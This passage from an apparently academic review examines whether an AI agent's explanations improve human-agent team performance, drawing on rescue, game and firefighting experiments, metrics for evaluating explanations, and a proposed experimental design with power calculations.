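| The agent's planned order of targets | What next | −9 points | 4.05 |
| Graph of the team's performance | What next | 0 points | 4.30 |

People trusted the planned order more than the numbers, but hit fewer missiles with it. The two displays in each pair had quite different effects. The question a display is meant to answer therefore seems to matter less than whether people can act on the display quickly. The groups did not differ significantly in how aware of the situation they felt.

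The poor result for the plan came from sessions in which no agent was aiming, so the display was giving advice on what to shoot rather than explaining a teammate's behaviour. When the aiming agent was present, people scored higher whether or not they had a display, and those who could see its plan left more of the aiming to it than several other groups did. Daronnat and colleagues contradict themselves on how trust differed in those sessions and on whether displays that inform work better than displays that recommend, so neither point can count as a finding.

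Explanations can also have effects that speed and score don't measure. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people supervise simulated firefighting robots. The robots assigned each decision, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue a victim, either to themselves or to the person. When the robots explained the potential consequences, people disagreed with the assignments more often and took more decisions back, especially in morally sensitive situations.

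If the medic hears an explanation of what might happen to a victim under the rubble and calls the engineer back, the team may take longer to search the building. Researchers who measured only search time would count the delay as a drawback of explaining, even though the medic used the explanation to direct her teammate, which was one of the reasons for wanting it.

### Why some teams gained nothing

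Harbers and colleagues offer several reasons why their explanations saved no time. The later experiments make some of them more convincing than others.

The first is that reading takes time, which may have cancelled out whatever the team gained from better coordination. The results of the RescueBot experiment and those of the Minecraft experts fit this account. It would also explain why arrows on the map did well, since players hardly have to read them. But researchers can't tell from total time alone whether reading cancelled out a gain or there was no gain at all. They would also have to record how often the players duplicated each other's work.

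Another reason is that people could already predict the agent. Several participants in the block experiment said they had assumed it would cooperate, and it did. In the Minecraft experiment, the researchers had tuned the agent with 30 pilot participants to make it highly cooperative. Harbers and colleagues suggest testing an agent with a hidden weakness, such as colour blindness, to see whether explanations help people adapt to it sooner.

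The task may also be too simple. In the block game, people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the fifth kitchen in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The same people played with the same kinds of agent as in the other kitchens, and the predictions were about as accurate, but the players had little to coordinate and the predictions made no difference.

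Small samples explain some of the null results. With 16 participants, or with the 38 in the 2026 study of spoken and written messages, researchers can miss an effect large enough to matter to a team. But small samples don't explain the losses, such as Minecraft experts becoming significantly slower. Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they do detect, so the gains for novices may be smaller than reported.

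Some results from actual teamwork are more encouraging. Fernandes and Sardinha cite work by Mercado and colleagues in which a more transparent assistant raised both trust and performance among people who managed unmanned vehicles. Together, the experiments suggest that an explanation helps when the agent's next move is hard to guess, when it affects what the person should do, and when explaining it takes less time than a mistake would waste. The medic's question about the rubble meets the first two conditions. A short sentence might well meet the third, but a displayed tree probably would not.

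### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often call an explanation successful because people liked it. They want experiments to measure whether an explanation changes what people do, and they describe several ways to do so:

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness |
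|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people can predict the agent's next move or moves | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long plans |
| Goal | Whether they can pick the agent's goal from a list | Someone has to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Subgoal | Whether they can predict what it will try to achieve next | Researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Counterfactual | Whether they know what would make it act differently | The smallest sufficient change is costly to find |
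| Joint task | The team's score | A team may do well without explanations |
| Conflict | How often teammates block each other or attempt the same job | Hard to measure |
| Time | How long people take to answer or finish | Varies for many other reasons |

Gyevnar and Towers assign the first four measures to debugging and the next two to teamwork, and use time for both. That division seems too strict for the medic, who has to predict what the engineer will do before she can plan around it. The test of goals would suit her case. Researchers could train one engineer to search and another to rescue, show people the step east that fits both goals, and ask which engineer they are watching.

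An explanation must not give away the answer to the test question. If it contains the words "I am exploring", participants can answer correctly by repeating them, without understanding the agent's behaviour. Researchers could instead ask about something that isn't in the explanation, such as whether the engineer will come back for the rubble.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group without explanations. In some studies, this group could receive only a description of the agent's next action, so that comparing the groups would show what the reasons add. They illustrate their measures with a small grid world but report no trials with participants.

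### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments compares a symbolic agent's explanations with those of a trained agent. The block experiment and the one with predicted moves can't be used to make this comparison, because their tasks, agents and information all differ.

Suppose researchers give one group a BDI engineer that explains itself from its trace, and another group a trained engineer that explains itself through a surrogate tree. If the first group saves more victims, the BDI engineer may simply be better at rescue work. Each engineer therefore also needs a group that receives no explanations. Let B₁ and B₀ be the average scores of teams with the BDI engineer, with and without explanations, and let N₁ and N₀ be the same for the trained network. The researchers then want to know

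(B₁ − B₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

If explanations raise the BDI teams' score from 20 to 26 and the network teams' score from 25 to 28, the difference in gains is 6 − 3 = 3. The symbolic explanations help more, even though the network teams score higher overall.

Detecting a difference between differences takes many participants. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual significance level, researchers need about 63 people in each group. To detect a difference between differences of the same size, they would need about 126 in each of four groups, or roughly 500 in all. Having each person work both with and without explanations would reduce the number, but researchers would have to vary the order of the two conditions because people improve with practice.

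Another way to equalise the engineers is to train the network to imitate the BDI program. Both would then behave almost identically, and participants could receive sentences of the same length at the same moments. But the programmers' words already describe the behaviour this network would learn, so it would be unusually easy to explain. A thorough test would therefore also include a network that learned from rewards alone.

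The task should include moves that could be made for more than one reason, and a change partway through, such as a jammed door, to expose explanations that only sound right. The researchers should measure people's skill before assigning them to groups. Another group could receive plausible but false explanations, much as Wang and colleagues used random predictions. If that group did as well as the others until the door jammed and then fell behind, the gap would directly measure how much faithful explanations help a team.
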